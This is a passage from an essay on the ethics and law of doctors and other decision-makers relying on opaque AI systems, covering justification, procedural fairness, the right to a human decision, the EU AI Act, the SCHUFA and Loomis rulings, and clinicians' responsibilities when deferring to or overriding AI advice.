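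Babushkina concludes that nobody should use AI in decisions without some additional way to check whether its outputs are true. Confirming every output separately would be too strict a requirement, since doctors do not do that with blood counts either. But if the hospital has compared the system's outputs with the confirmed diagnoses of similar patients, Dr Evans can cite that comparison as a check. She also has to have looked for defeaters, because saying she had no reason to doubt the output means little if she never asked the patient about implants.

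A better answer would be, "About two in three patients with your results have this disease. I checked that the hospital had tested the system on people like you, and I looked for signs that it was wrong. I treated you because missing the disease would have been much worse than treating you unnecessarily." Doctors can say about as much for many laboratory tests. The system's record supports only the doctor's belief that the patient was probably ill. She must herself be able to defend the claim that missing the disease would have been much worse, preferably because she asked him about it beforehand.

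Even with this answer, he cannot dispute the system's reasoning. He can correct a wrong entry in his record, but if the system gave too much weight to his age, neither of them will know. This matters less to a patient, who mainly wants the right diagnosis, than to someone refused a loan, who also wants to know what he could change or challenge. Learning that the score is right about most people does not help him show that it is wrong about him.

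### Better outcomes and fair procedures

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that these systems lead to fewer mistakes. Buijsman reads their arguments as resting on an outcome-based view of procedural justice, that is, of what makes a way of reaching decisions fair. The philosopher John Rawls called a procedure imperfect but just if it leads to the right result often enough. Criminal trials, for example, sometimes convict innocent people, but even a wrong verdict can be justified if the court followed a good procedure. On this view, Dr Evans's diagnosis was justified even though it was wrong. Alex London adds that choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones can harm patients whose diseases then go undetected.

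Buijsman's first objection, made on the defenders' own terms, is that a more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions if people use it badly. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI assistance. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

Explanations can also help people correct mistakes later. Suppose an opaque system leads to 150 wrong decisions per 1,000 and an explainable one to 170. If the people affected get 10 decisions corrected when they don't know the reasons and 40 when they do, 140 errors remain with the opaque system and 130 with the explainable one. With other numbers the opaque system would leave fewer errors, and Buijsman concedes that the outcome-based argument then gives no reason to reject it. He also admits that current methods of explanation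 often fail to improve decisions.

Other critics think that fairness requires more than good results. Buijsman cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have the chance to be heard even if the court would reach the right result without it. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests, so that they can plan how to meet the rules and challenge mistakes. Lazar holds that power over people is legitimate in a democracy only if it is explained, even if it is used well. Publishing a system's aims, error rates and known biases would partly meet these demands, but Buijsman points out that it would not help much with challenging a single decision.

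His own solution is to make sure that people can explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the system. He gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Clinicians then make the diagnosis from test results that they understand.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests.
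- At a health insurer, a system automatically approves claims with high scores. Employees examine the rest without AI assistance, so there is always somebody who can explain a rejection.

These designs give the affected person a human reason where he most needs one, but part of the explanation can still depend on the system. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed the real illness, the clinician can explain her diagnosis but may not be able to explain why nobody ordered that test. If only the AI system flagged a woman's scan, nobody can tell her what in the scan triggered the flag, although the later tests will usually matter more to her. The designs also don't help a clinician who can't check her system's diagnosis by other means.

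### When the system is right

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusion as human experts, its decisions can lack a kind of respect owed to the people they affect. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply as human moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison or a doctor decides on a life-changing treatment, somebody should appreciate what this means for that person and take responsibility for it. Reporting a system's output does not do this. Susienka therefore defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, to be worked out through public debate. She also worries that people who hand over such decisions may stop exercising their own moral judgment.

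The argument seems stronger for a prison sentence than for a diagnosis. A prison sentence is partly a judgment on what someone did, so it matters who makes it, whereas a diagnosis is true or false whoever makes it. Most patients would presumably prefer an accurate, impersonal diagnosis to a wrong one from someone who cares. Susienka objects that people deserve a judgment about their own case instead of a report about others like them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients, and a 66% risk of disease is a good reason to treat an individual patient.

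Dr Evans can defer on the diagnosis and still give her patient much of what Susienka asks for. She can find out what a bleed would mean for him, decide with him whether to accept the risk, and be there if it goes wrong. She fails to give him this if she treats the output as having already settled these matters.

### Whether to use an opaque system at all

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put the burden of proof on those who want to use opaque AI systems. They argue that, other things being equal, people should choose a more predictable system or do the work themselves unless the opaque system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines processes or saves resources. They write mainly about the military but think their arguments also apply to medicine, with adjustments.

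Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. Their example is a commander who can handle the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She may hand some tasks to an opaque system so that she can judge the rest well, provided she has no better alternative, such as help from colleagues. A doctor alone at night with 40 scans to read is in a similar position. But Wood and Rebera hold that no one should deploy such a system without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

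This default is weaker than it looks. A hospital can nearly always claim that a system streamlines something, so the exception for streamlining could cover almost every case. A gain in speed should count only if the time saved helps patients more than any resulting errors harm them. Wood and Rebera also rely heavily on the character of the person in charge, who has to notice when her own judgment is failing. Tired people are often bad at this, so a hospital should decide before the night shift which scans the system may handle.

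Wood and Rebera say that when machines take over human tasks, responsibility may be redistributed but is never eliminated. This is a sensible rule for organising work, because somebody should always be in charge of how a system is used. But it does not follow that somebody is to blame for every harm, as the lost vehicle on Mars shows.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends), and disregard, override or reverse an output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

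EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law can therefore cover a score even when a person makes the final decision. It is unclear how far the same reasoning would apply to a clinician who nearly always follows a system's diagnosis.

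American courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced to six years in prison objected that the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and whose maker kept its workings secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also receive a written warning about the program's limits, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. This last requirement resembles Buijsman's proposal that people should be able to explain the decision without the system. But a judge can find other reasons after the score has influenced her, and may honestly believe that they were decisive. According to Susienka, COMPAS has often been used on its own, although it was not meant to be.

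Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, for reasons like those in "Do people who work with AI still judge for themselves?". He says the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the employee who could have overridden the system. Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, compares such employees to a car's crumple zones because they absorb the blame although they only partly control the system.

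Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and Green doesn't conclude that people should lose the power to override. For a hospital, getting that evidence would mean testing whether its clinicians notice the system's errors under normal working conditions. If they miss most of them, it would be unfair to blame Dr Evans for missing one, even though she had an override button.

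### What a co-decider can responsibly do

A clinician can accept an AI system's advice when she has weighed it alongside her own reasons and the hospital or the maker has tested the system on similar patients. She can then explain the diagnosis to the patient by pointing to evidence such as a shadow on the scan. If the system hasn't been tested on similar patients, she can still treat its output as a reason to look again, but its record on other patients shouldn't make her more confident in what she finds.

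A clinician can defer to an AI adviser if someone with the relevant knowledge has justified a policy of deferring in such cases and she has looked for reasons not to defer in this one. The policy should state which patients it covers, what evidence supports it and who answers for it. Without such a policy, she is vouching for the system herself, and she should defer only if she knows its record well enough to defend doing so.

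When she overrides the system, she should record the reason before she knows how the case turns out. One sentence is usually enough, such as "The examination finding lowers the risk, and the system had only the scan." The record protects her if she turns out to be wrong, and the hospital can use it when it audits overrides.

A clinician should tell her patient that an AI system advised her, what it recommended and whether she followed it. If possible, she should do this before the decision, while he can still mention things that might affect it, such as an old operation or a fear of bleeding. In an emergency, she may have to explain afterwards. She doesn't have to describe how a neural network works, but she should not present the system's conclusion as something she saw for herself.

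If two options are about equally good, she should prefer the one she can reverse. This is especially important when she can't inspect the system's reasoning, because evidence of a mistake may only appear later. For example, she might arrange another scan before an operation.

Finally, she can refuse to use the system. She has good reason to refuse if she does not know what it is for or where it fails, if the patient is far outside its range, or if the hospital gives her no real chance to disagree with it. But she must also answer for refusing, because with the accuracies used above, working without the system could mean up to 150 more errors per 1,000 cases.

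Many of the necessary checks, such as finding out which inputs the system receives and tracking its errors, are beyond any single clinician, so the hospital has to do them. It should also name someone who understands the system and has the authority to switch it off, which would help meet the tracing condition. Clinicians need enough time to consider an output, and need to know that the hospital won't punish a reasonable override that turns out badly. The maker has to disclose the system's known weaknesses and make the hospital's checks possible.

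When the system harms a patient, the hospital should also investigate what went wrong, even if no clinician was careless, and tell the patient what it finds. Dr Evans's patient was injured by a treatment he did not need, so he should be able to get compensation without having to prove that she was at fault.
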